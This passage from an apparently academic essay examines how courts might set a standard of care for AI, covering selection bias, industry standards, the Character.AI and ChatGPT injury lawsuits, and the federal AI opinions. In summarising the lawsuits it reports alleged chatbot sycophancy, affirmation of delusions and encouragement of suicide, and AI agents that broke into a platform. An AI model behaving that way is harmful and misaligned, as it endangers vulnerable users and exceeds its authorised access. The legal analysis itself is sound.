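The term in brackets is the selection bias from the survey statisticians' formula, and w is the share of that bias that enters the judge's beliefs, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it.

In the invented example used earlier, vivid type A failures are 10% of all failures but about 85% of those that lead to opinions. Let w be one half. A judge who hears a type A case then estimates that 55% of failures are of type A, and a judge who hears a type B case estimates 5%. If cases reached court at random, these estimates would average 10%, the true share. Individual rules would be poor, but later courts could compare errors in both directions. With the skewed sample, the estimates average 47.5%, and most are too high.

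No experiment has measured w for judges making rules. The evidence Schauer cites on judges concerns decisions about single cases. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) found that a figure mentioned early on influences the damages that judges award, and Fariña, Arce and Novo (2003) found anchoring in judges' verdicts and sentences in criminal cases. These results show that judges are susceptible to anchoring, but they do not show that the facts of one dispute distort a judge's view of a whole class of cases. Schauer also argues that a real case distorts a rule more than an imagined one, but he presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

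Hindsight bias may matter more for negligence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome thought it had been more likely than people who didn't know it did. A court in a negligence case normally knows that the injury happened. In the earlier example of a $50,000 test that would prevent a $10 million injury, skipping the test was reasonable when the chance of injury was 0.3%. If knowing about the injury makes that chance seem like 0.6%, the expected harm appears to be $60,000 and the developer loses.

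Unlike selection, hindsight bias would affect courts' judgments even if the injuries they saw were perfectly representative, and it consistently makes the standard stricter. Hylton's argument about settlement implies a more lenient standard, since careful defendants are overrepresented in the cases that courts decide. The two effects could partly offset each other, but nobody knows their relative sizes, and a court would have no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

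### Whether later cases repair the damage

Defenders of the common law reply that later judges correct mistakes. Schauer thinks this process goes wrong in two opposite ways.

Courts may change good rules too often. Every general rule sometimes gives the wrong result, and people are more likely to litigate when it does. A rule might work in 9,900 of 10,000 situations and fail in 100. If 5% of the failures reach an appeal court but only 0.01% of the successes do, the court will see about five failures for every success. It could easily conclude that the rule needs replacing, even though the rule is right 99% of the time. In Hadfield's model the judge makes the same kind of mistake for a different reason, because the existing rule has changed who ends up in court.

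Courts may also leave bad rules in place because, as Landes and Posner argued, disputes with a predictable result settle. The disputes that still reach judges are at the edges of the rule, where its meaning is uncertain. Repeat players have some incentive to challenge the core of the rule anyway, but Schauer expects correction to lag behind error. When a suitable case does come, it is again a single case and may be as unusual as the first.

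The two problems may not both be serious for the same rule at once, because the first requires people to litigate when a rule clearly works against them and the second requires them to settle. Which one is more serious probably depends on who bears the loss. An insurer or a large company can afford to challenge a clear rule in the hope of changing it, but an injured person whose lawyer works for a share of the winnings usually cannot. AI precedent could then be too easy to change where it hurts developers and too hard to change where it hurts the people their systems injure.

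In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply published alongside Schauer's article, Emily Sherwin accepts his account of the biases but argues that ordinary legal habits limit them. Judges believe they must follow precedent, so they read earlier opinions before deciding. A judge tempted to abandon a rule because it works badly in the present case will usually find at least one earlier case in which it worked well. Sherwin thinks one or a few such examples may be enough to limit the bias of an appeal judge, who has not watched the witnesses give evidence.

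When no precedent applies, judges look for analogies. In 1929, a Kentucky court had to decide whether part of a cave belonged to the owner of the land above it or the owner of the entrance. In Sherwin's version of the problem, earlier cases had given underground minerals to the surface owner, so the court treats the cave the same way. She does not think the similarity proves anything, because caves and minerals are alike for this purpose only if it makes sense to give everything underground to the surface owner, and that rule needs its own justification. Searching for analogies still helps, because a judge who has looked through many earlier cases has more situations in mind when writing. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, which do less harm when they are wrong.

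Sherwin has no data, and she calls these habits partial correctives. She also considers them fragile, because a judge who thinks hard about whether a precedent gives the right answer has less reason to follow it. The benefit therefore depends on judges following precedent without much reflection, a habit she suspects a century of criticism has already weakened.

Reading precedents helps correct for the oddities of a single case but does little to correct for selection, because the precedents went through the same filter. In the example, a judge who reads ten earlier opinions will find that eight or nine of them concern type A failures. Her estimate will be closer to those of other judges who read the same opinions, but it will still average 47.5% if she continues to give the cases half the weight. She may also become more confident in it. Analogies to another field correct for selection better.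 A judge who compares an AI records system to a hospital laboratory draws on disputes selected by a different filter, though the hospital studies showed that malpractice claims are hardly a representative sample either.

Schauer recommends restraint. Courts could wait until they have seen several disputes of the same kind, decide early ones on narrow grounds, or give no reasons. Waiting has the same limitation as reading precedents, because the additional cases come from the same source, and he warns that judges may interpret the later cases in light of the first. An AI developer deciding this year how much testing to do also gains nothing from a careful opinion ten years later, and an opinion without reasons gives the developer no standard to follow.

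Schauer does not conclude that legislatures would do better. Megan's Law, which requires the authorities to tell communities about sex offenders living nearby, is named after a murdered seven-year-old, and lobbyists deliberately bring legislators vivid examples. But he thinks legislators may be freer to consider other cases because they do not have to decide the one used as an example. He and Richard Zeckhauser later extended the argument to regulators.

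### Borrowing a standard from outside the case

To decide what counts as reasonable care, a judge can look beyond the facts of one dispute to what engineers, professional bodies or legislators have already said about the risk. For example, a court that relies on an engineering organisation's technical standard, such as a stability test for ladders, is using the experience of people who have seen many accidents. Borrowing from these sources might therefore reduce w, the weight that a single case carries.

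Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined how courts use technical and industry standards. They searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions linking such standards to liability, read the results, and kept 107 in which the court discussed that link in substance. The decisions cover products from forklifts to bicycle helmets, as well as services such as electricity supply.

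Their central finding is that courts almost never let a standard decide the case. Complying with a standard rarely protects a defendant completely, and violating one is rarely enough to make the defendant liable. In a 2022 federal case from Michigan, the court treated the national electrical safety code only as evidence of what due care required. The same year, a Washington court rejected the argument that regulations set the standard of care, because a careful company might have to do more than the regulations required. Judge Hand took the same position on industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper*.

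A statute or official permit can carry more weight than a private code. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself prove carelessness if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. In the Michigan case, the defendant's breach of an Army Corps of Engineers permit counted in this way, while the private code remained evidence. Obeying a safety law, however, does not prove reasonable care.

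Courts disagree much more in product liability. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2023 that a maker cannot defend a product's design by showing that it complied with industry or government standards, because the question is whether the product was defective, not whether the maker behaved reasonably. California's supreme court allowed evidence of industry custom in 2018 for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible. The type of defect also matters. A New York federal court considered industry standards potentially useful in judging a design but largely irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, which depends on whether the item departed from its own design. In warning cases, even a voluntary standard can help the plaintiff get to a jury.

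Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the argument was about evidence instead of duty. Courts asked whether an expert had chosen a standard that applied to the defendant, and whether jurors would mistake it for the law. Some refused to let plaintiffs use workplace safety rules against manufacturers, because the rules are addressed to employers. The publication date of a standard also mattered. A Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry knew in 1974. A federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard for the narrower purpose of showing that a safer design had been feasible.

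The survey's 107 decisions are, by its own account, not comprehensive, and it describes types of ruling without counting how common each is. The researchers used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case notes and to draft the analysis, which they then revised. At least one footnote mistakenly cites a Pennsylvania decision and a New York decision as a single Michigan case. The survey's general finding is more reliable than its account of any particular ruling, because it agrees with the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law. Under that summary, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses, whereas compliance counts in the maker's favour but is not conclusive. The decisions are also reported ones, so they have been through every stage of selection.

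### Whose experience a borrowed standard contains

A standard borrowed from industry helps a court only if its writers had a better sample of failures than the court, or at least one with different faults. For older technologies, they often did. Hurwitz and Lu describe a common sequence: accidents reveal a weakness, lawsuits publicise it, the industry writes down better practice, and courts then treat that practice as a benchmark. American railway companies developed standards for couplers and brakes in this way before Congress made them compulsory. Their engineers could learn from breakdowns and near misses that injured nobody, and from injuries that never led to a claim. A court that used their standards therefore gained some information about failures that would never come before it.

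But the people who write industry standards may have interests of their own. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, the record raised doubts about whether the committee behind a supposed consensus standard represented a broad range of interests. Plaintiffs in a 2020 case against the gun maker Remington argued that the industry's standards were too lax. Companies that pay for a standard and must comply with it have a reason to prefer one that is inexpensive to meet. If the cases that reach judgment already overrepresent careful defendants, as Hylton argues, a lenient industry standard would push the law further toward leniency. It would help only where the court was otherwise inclined to demand too much, for instance because of hindsight.

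AI standards are currently a weak source of outside experience. Standard-setting bodies have published several before the industry has much of an accident record or any settled engineering practice, which Hurwitz and Lu consider historically unusual. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies. Both mainly describe how an organisation should identify, test for and document risks, and neither specifies how safe a particular system has to be. A developer could follow either one and still miss the hazard that injured someone. Hurwitz and Lu argue that a new custom deserves less weight in court because it reflects little accumulated learning. By the same reasoning, it can do little to correct a court's unrepresentative sample of failures.

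For now, borrowing standards is more likely to bring their writers' assumptions into AI law than to reduce the effects of selection. Courts refuse to treat standards as conclusive, which keeps this risk small but also limits how much good a well-informed standard could do. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will defer to AI developers' customs as they do to doctors', partly because AI engineers have no licensing body to discipline them.

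Legislatures can remove that safeguard. Texas law presumes that a car maker is not liable if its design met federal safety standards, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate. Michigan went further with medicines and made approval by the Food and Drug Administration a complete defence, with a few exceptions. Under a similar law for AI, liability would depend largely on the failures considered by whoever wrote the approved standard, rather than on those that reached the courts, and the standard would not cover any failures its writers had overlooked.

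## The lawsuits over injuries blamed on AI

If courts write a standard of care for AI models, they will probably start with chatbots. Since 2024, families and injured users have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT, alleging that conversations with a chatbot led to suicide, self-harm or delusions. As of early December 2026, no chatbot maker appears to have lost a judgment over a death or injury. It was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December.

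### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. According to a case summary by Quimbee, a legal study service, his therapist did not know about the app and blamed his troubles on social media. The link to the chatbot could easily have gone unnoticed.

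His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had just rehired both men. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, her claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards to stop a child from forming an unhealthy relationship with a bot. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that she also alleged the app responded inadequately when her son wrote about harming himself.

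The company asked the judge to dismiss the whole case, arguing that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the company cited a line of cases in which courts had thrown out negligence and product claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. As a fallback, it argued that the app was a service and so fell outside product liability law.

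Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard argument in April 2025 and issued her *Order* on 21 May. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let several other claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google for its alleged role in developing the technology.

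Conway treated Character.AI as a product under Florida law to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect, while an upsetting opinion falls under ideas and expressions. A bot that encourages self-harm is harder to classify, because the harm comes through words but may result from how the company designed and tested the system.

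Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. Mealey's (2025), a legal news service, reported that she had found the outputs unprotected, which overstates the ruling because she left that question for later in the case.

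Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she decided only that Garcia would have a remedy if she could prove her account, not whether the company had been careless or its app had caused the death. Her order does not bind other courts, but it could still affect who sues. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that it would encourage plaintiffs' lawyers to bring more cases, even though early wins of this kind might give them false hope.

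The parties agreed to settle before trial, on 7 January 2026, and Conway dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Legal Newsline dates her order to the same day. The defendants also settled four other suits, in New York, Colorado and Texas, without disclosing the terms. They may have settled because they had more at stake than Garcia, since a verdict for her would have helped every family that sued later, or because they worried about an unpredictable jury.

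Character.AI announced on 12 October 2026 that it was entering Chapter 11 bankruptcy, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million in its filing. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property and to provide transition services through former Character.AI employees it had hired, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report. Character.AI blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds". It also had much larger competitors, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. A Chapter 11 filing normally halts suits against the bankrupt company, so bankruptcy is another way disputes can leave the courts without a ruling on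 care, and the models of settlement don't include it.

### What Garcia left undecided

No court had to decide whether an age check and a prompt to call a crisis line would have been enough, or whether reasonable care required keeping minors off companion chatbots altogether. Character.AI eventually adopted both kinds of precaution, but no judge weighed their burden against the harm they would prevent. No jury had to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a struggling teenager's life.

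The speech question is also unresolved. In its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis of the question cursory. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and *Garcia* settled before any appeals court had reviewed the order. Another trial judge could therefore reach the opposite conclusion and end a similar suit before anyone examined the developer's precautions.

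It is also unclear how far the ruling on products extends. Character.AI was an app with visible features, such as its sign-up process, that a court could examine without judging what the bots wrote. A frontier developer may supply only the underlying model, which other companies build into their own products. The claims against Google might have clarified how much responsibility falls on a company further up the supply chain, but they ended in the same settlement.

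### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Many of these questions could come up again in the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, also known as JCCP 5431. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from four California counties. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the evidence and legal questions the cases share. Of the eight suits in the original petition, five concern people who died and three were brought by people who survived, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) and the motion filed with it.

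The suits arise from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, as Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* notes. The families who sought coordination allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn users of the risks. They also allege a set of design defects:

- a persistent memory that stored intimate personal details
- human mannerisms that imitated empathy
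- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user felt
- a push towards long conversations, available at any hour
- a failure to recognise acute distress or delusions and respond to them

OpenAI supported coordination, but two of the plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine, whose teenage son had died, and First County Bank, which represents a dead woman's estate. They may simply have wanted to avoid delay, because the order paused all 12 cases until the state assigned a coordination judge.

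The petitioners wanted to avoid inconsistent rulings in a field with very little appellate authority. This worry was reasonable because state courts have long disagreed about the economic loss rule. But coordination also gives one judge's first opinion far more influence. Under Schauer's theory of how single cases mislead judges, seeing a dozen disputes at once should help this judge. The disputes all involve the same product and mostly the same allegations, though, so he can learn little from them about other kinds of failure.

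The proceeding has moved slowly, and a trial of whether OpenAI took reasonable care still appears to be some way off. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) adds that Microsoft is also a defendant. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring Garcia's suit, filed four more cases with its co-counsel on 14 October and expects them to join the proceeding.

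### Suits at the edges

In most of these cases the injured person was the one using the chatbot, but First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. A woman has also sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, the opinion will leave open what reasonable care towards such victims would have involved.

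The case closest to an everyday AI error is a Florida pastor's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Many people presumably get poor medical advice from chatbots but aren't harmed enough to sue, so courts will tend to see bad advice only when it ends in an emergency.

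Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts now have similar claims before them, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

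The states' suits cover more kinds of failure than the private ones, partly because a state does not need an injured client whose damages will pay for the case. Violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice are prominent, but the attorneys general also complain of poor tax advice, harm to critical thinking, the collection of children's data and agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California sued in November over agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

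This breadth has a drawback, because the main question in a deception case is whether the company misled people. A court could rule against OpenAI for exaggerating how safe ChatGPT was without deciding how safe it had to be. Another developer might respond to such a ruling by promising less about safety.

### How these failures got through

Each of the private suits has an identifiable victim, usually with a severe injury, and a defendant that seemed able to pay. The plaintiffs also have unusually good evidence, because chatbots keep a record of their output.

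Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes the conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Whether or not a court accepts this, the family can point to specific sentences and dates. A hospital patient whose AI-written summary left out her allergy would have no such record.

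Chat logs also influence which questions seem important. They record the system's replies in great detail, but not which tests the developer skipped or what its staff knew. Until discovery produces that evidence, a judge will know far more about the chatbot's replies than about the developer's reasons for releasing it.

A defendant's wealth affects which injuries lead to lawsuits. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it easy to see why Garcia's lawyers also sued Google. If a small developer gives a model away and then closes, a family with an equally strong claim may find nobody worth suing. Courts will therefore hear mostly about large companies' precautions, even if smaller developers take fewer.

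A few specialist firms handle most of the litigation. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021, and the Tech Justice Law Project filed Garcia's suit and then took on five more families with claims against Character.AI. Both were among the lawyers who sought to have the ChatGPT cases coordinated. The first five Character.AI cases settled, although Galanter's theory suggests that repeat players like these firms might hold out for a favourable precedent. Lawyers have to follow their clients' wishes, and a grieving family may prefer a settlement to several more years in court.

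These firms learned their methods from suits against social media companies. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts held prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Meta later agreed to a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, which a federal judge approved after questioning lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta.

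An AI failure is easier to sue over if it resembles something lawyers have already sued over successfully, a kind of selection that the economic models do not include. Lawyers can easily adapt claims about emotional dependence, engaging design and harm to children from social media lawsuits. To sue over a subtly wrong medical summary or an agent that ignored its instructions, they would have to develop much of the legal theory themselves and pay for the experts.

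### The precautions in dispute

The complaints are already specific about what their authors think a careful developer would do.

| Precaution | Where it comes up |
|---|---|
| Checking users' ages and limiting what minors can do | *Garcia* and the states' suits |
| Recognising a crisis and directing the user to help | *Garcia* and the San Francisco cases |
| Giving users and parents ways to report or control harmful conversations | *Garcia* and Character.AI's later changes |
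| Reducing flattery, imitation of human emotion and other features that encourage dependence | The San Francisco cases and the states' suits |
| Testing adequately before release | The San Francisco cases and the states' suits |
| Warning users about risks and describing safety accurately | The San Francisco cases and the states' suits |
| Warning others about a dangerous user | The Florida State University suit |

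Most of these precautions deal with one person's conversations with a chatbot. They would do little to stop a model from helping someone attack a computer network, or an agent from damaging a company's files. Safety testing is the exception, because a duty to test could apply to any hazard. But if courts work out what counts as adequate testing from cases about suicide and delusion, they may require thorough tests of how a model handles distress and give little guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities.

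### Standards without a judgment

AI companies have adopted some precautions before any court required them. After the lawsuits began, Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources, and then parental controls. In October 2025, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI has also added protections for young users. The timing suggests litigation contributed, although senators were also investigating Character.AI's safety practices that year.

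One company's change can put pressure on the rest of the industry. Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said he hoped other companies would follow Character.AI's age limit, Bloomberg Law reported in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. After the settlement, his firm and Character.AI promised in a joint statement to keep working on youth safety. According to Duffy, the company also committed in the statement to "push others across the industry to adopt similar safety standards".

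Plaintiffs in later lawsuits can use such changes as evidence. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a company's later improvements to prove that it was careless or that its product was defective, because that would discourage improvements. She can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability, so the San Francisco plaintiffs may have more freedom to use OpenAI's changes. The rule also generally does not bar evidence of changes by companies that are not being sued, so lawyers for a family suing OpenAI could point to Character.AI's age limit to argue that a safer design was clearly possible.

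In this way a settled case could help set the standard for a company that had no part in it. But nobody has tested whether the precaution is good. Character.AI adopted its age limit while it was defending several lawsuits and trying to repair its reputation. A developer in that position may do more than the Hand formula would justify, or may choose whatever looks best to the public. If a court later treats the result as industry practice, it will be relying on a company's reaction to a handful of extreme cases.

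Other developers can see that Character.AI changed its product, but not what it paid or promised. Settlements with states are more useful to them because they are usually public. If OpenAI settles with the attorneys general, the agreement would not be precedent, but it may give other developers the first detailed list of precautions that government lawyers consider acceptable.

### How much harm lies behind the suits

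These cases may be highly selected and still point to a large and serious problem. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discussed suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. The San Francisco petitioners count 67.7 million users in the United States. If those users are typical, roughly 100,000 of them have such conversations each week.

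Even a small improvement could matter at that scale. Suppose, for illustration, that better crisis responses would prevent one death or serious injury a week for every 100,000 of these users. That would be 12 a week, or more than 600 a year. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed 16 suits against OpenAI in California by mid-October 2026. Under this assumption, the suits would be a small fraction of the preventable injuries, but a rule based on them would still address the right problem.

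Companion chatbots may present a similar risk. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that, according to public reports, Character.AI's users averaged more than two hours a day with its bots. Duffy cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots daily. A court that required sensible protections for minors would therefore affect many more people than the few families who sued. The chatbot suits could be quite a representative sample of failures if each failure is weighted by its expected harm.

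The weak point in this argument is causation. OpenAI's figure counts conversations about suicide, whether or not they made anyone worse. About 14 per 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, and many would leave behind conversations about their distress. The logs in some of the lawsuits may show ChatGPT encouraging suicide, but such logs cannot show how often it changes the outcome.

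Chatbots may also help some people through a crisis, and those people have no reason to sue. John McGinnis, a law professor whom JURIST quotes, argues against strict liability for AI on similar grounds, saying it compensates visible harm while discouraging systems whose benefits are mostly unseen. His objection is weaker against a negligence standard, which weighs the drawbacks of a precaution, but a judge can weigh only what someone puts in evidence. A rule that made chatbots end every conversation about suicide might have prevented some of the deaths in these suits while leaving more people with nobody to talk to.

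Discovery could fill part of this gap. The San Francisco petitioners expect it to cover terabytes of data. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. A random sample of conversations about suicide would show the San Francisco court how GPT-4o usually responded, including when nobody was hurt. But neither side has to ask for one, and each may prefer to rely on the examples that help its case.

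## AI court opinions set against known AI failures

The chatbot suits are a small part of AI litigation. Testing more broadly whether courts see a fair sample of AI failures means comparing a count of what judges have ruled on with a count of what has gone wrong. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) makes this comparison for American federal courts.

### What the federal opinions cover

In April 2026 they searched GovInfo, the US government's archive of federal court opinions, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They kept only opinions with the search term in the first ten pages, which left 727. One researcher read these and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The remaining 559 date from 2006 to 2026, and the yearly number has more than doubled since 2023.

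The team developed its topics by reading five batches of ten opinions, starting from a list of AI policy problems by the law professor Ryan Calo. The list includes safety and certification, but the team found no litigation on that subject. GPT-5 then sorted the remaining opinions by topic. When people checked 50 of its answers, agreement was close to perfect (kappa = 0.86). But a random 50 would contain only about three opinions on injuries and two on discrimination, so the check hardly tests the categories that matter most here.

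Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near harms involving AI. One researcher matched the database's categories to the court topics as far as possible.

| Topic of the opinions | Opinions | Share of opinions | Nearest incident category | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 28.79% | Devaluation of human effort | 0.20% |
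| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | 27.08% | None | – |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 18.34% | No single match | – |
| Data protection | 43 | 9.17% | Privacy and security | 7.69% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 8.10% | No single match | – |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 | 4.69% | Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.88% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.84% | None | – |
| No clear counterpart | – | – | System safety, failures and limitations | 26.42% |
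| Spread over several topics | – | – | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.53% |
| No clear counterpart | – | – | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 8.50% |

The shares of opinions are out of 469, not 559, apparently because they leave out 90 of the opinions on legal proceedings.

Yu and Hutson conclude that federal rulings depend more on which harms existing law recognises than on where AI causes harm. Many claims fail before a judge considers the harm, for instance because the user agreed to arbitration. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court rejected claims that Facebook's recommendations had promoted content linked to terrorist attacks. The court held that a statute protecting platforms from liability for their users' posts barred the claims, so it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the harm.

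They also blame the shortage of discrimination opinions on a requirement to prove intent. Constitutional claims do require such proof, but the main federal statute on employment discrimination also allows claims over practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally. A better explanation for the shortage of hiring cases may be that rejected applicants seldom know an algorithm was involved.

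### Few of the opinions concern a developer's care

The largest group, the 217 opinions on legal proceedings, mostly deals with people who filed court documents written by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

These are real AI failures, and they reach judges unusually easily because they appear in documents the judge is already reading. Nobody has to notice an injury, find a lawyer or file a suit. But the lawyer who relied on the system is the one in trouble, so judges have written far more about a user's duty to check AI output than about a developer's duty to make it reliable.

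Intellectual property opinions are common for a different reason. In 57 of the 135, one owner of an AI system sued another, typically over a patent, trademark or trade secret. Most of these disputes involve no failure in the sense used here, because no AI system harmed anyone or created a risk of harm. Their large share reflects the cases federal judges hear but does not distort a standard of care.

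The opinions most likely to contribute to a court-made safety standard are the 38 on harmful conduct. In 15 of them, under 3% of all 559 opinions, someone affected by an AI system was suing its owner. The number of lawsuits may be smaller, because one lawsuit can produce several opinions. In one dispute, Uber's model had flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault, but the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, who was then assaulted. In another, a railway allegedly relied on automated track monitoring instead of physical protections such as fencing. In both, the alleged carelessness was largely in how the company used the system's output, so the rulings may offer little guidance on how to build or test a model.

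### How much of the gap is real

Discrimination's share of the 469 opinions is low partly because legal filings and intellectual property take up more than half of them. Excluding those two topics and anti-competitive conduct, all of which have little counterpart among the incidents, leaves 189 opinions. Discrimination accounts for 11.6% of these, compared with 14.88% of incidents, so the gap shrinks from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

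Differences in labeling also partly explain why the opinions have no category for system safety failures. The incident database sorts events by what went wrong, whereas lawyers sort them by legal claim. A malfunction that injures someone becomes a negligence or product claim, so some of the 38 harmful conduct opinions are about safety failures. If all of them were, they would make up 20% of the 189 opinions, not far below the 26% of incidents. If only a handful were, the gap would be much larger. To find out, someone would have to sort the opinions and the incidents by the same scheme.

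The restriction to federal courts matters more. Copyright and patent claims must go to federal court. Most injury claims arise under state law and often stay in state court, as the San Francisco ChatGPT cases have. A federal sample will therefore contain too many intellectual property cases and too few injury cases, regardless of which harms AI systems cause.

It also misses one of the few rulings on whether an AI developer was careful. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT produced a false accusation against him. A Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, holding among other things that the company had not been negligent. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, note that the judge stressed ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers and the user's obligation to check its answers. A precedent that approves a defendant's precautions is what we would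 expect from Hylton's argument about settlement, but one ruling is hardly enough to test that argument.

Timing also widens the gap. The incidents run to March 2026, and most of the recent ones could not yet have led to an opinion. Outside the legal proceedings category, only 44 opinions concerned generative AI, 25 of them from 2025. Others deal with much older technology, such as an automated "logic tree" that flagged unemployment claims as possible fraud. Some of the gap will close as suits progress, but by then developers will be choosing precautions for newer systems.

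The search terms probably excluded some relevant opinions too. A judge can write about "driver assistance" in a car crash case or an "algorithm" in a benefits case without mentioning artificial intelligence in the first ten pages.

The main finding that holds up after these corrections is that there are few relevant opinions. In twenty years of recorded opinions, federal judges wrote a few dozen about injuries and similar harms involving AI, and even fewer about the people who build it. The percentages are much weaker evidence that courts see the wrong kinds of failure.

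### What incident databases miss

The incident database is also a selected sample of failures, though the comparison treats it as the whole population. Judging by the percentages, Yu and Hutson compared 988 classified incidents, but the database held 1,460 by mid-2026, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They describe six filters that an event must pass to be included: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and disclose it, and then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope.

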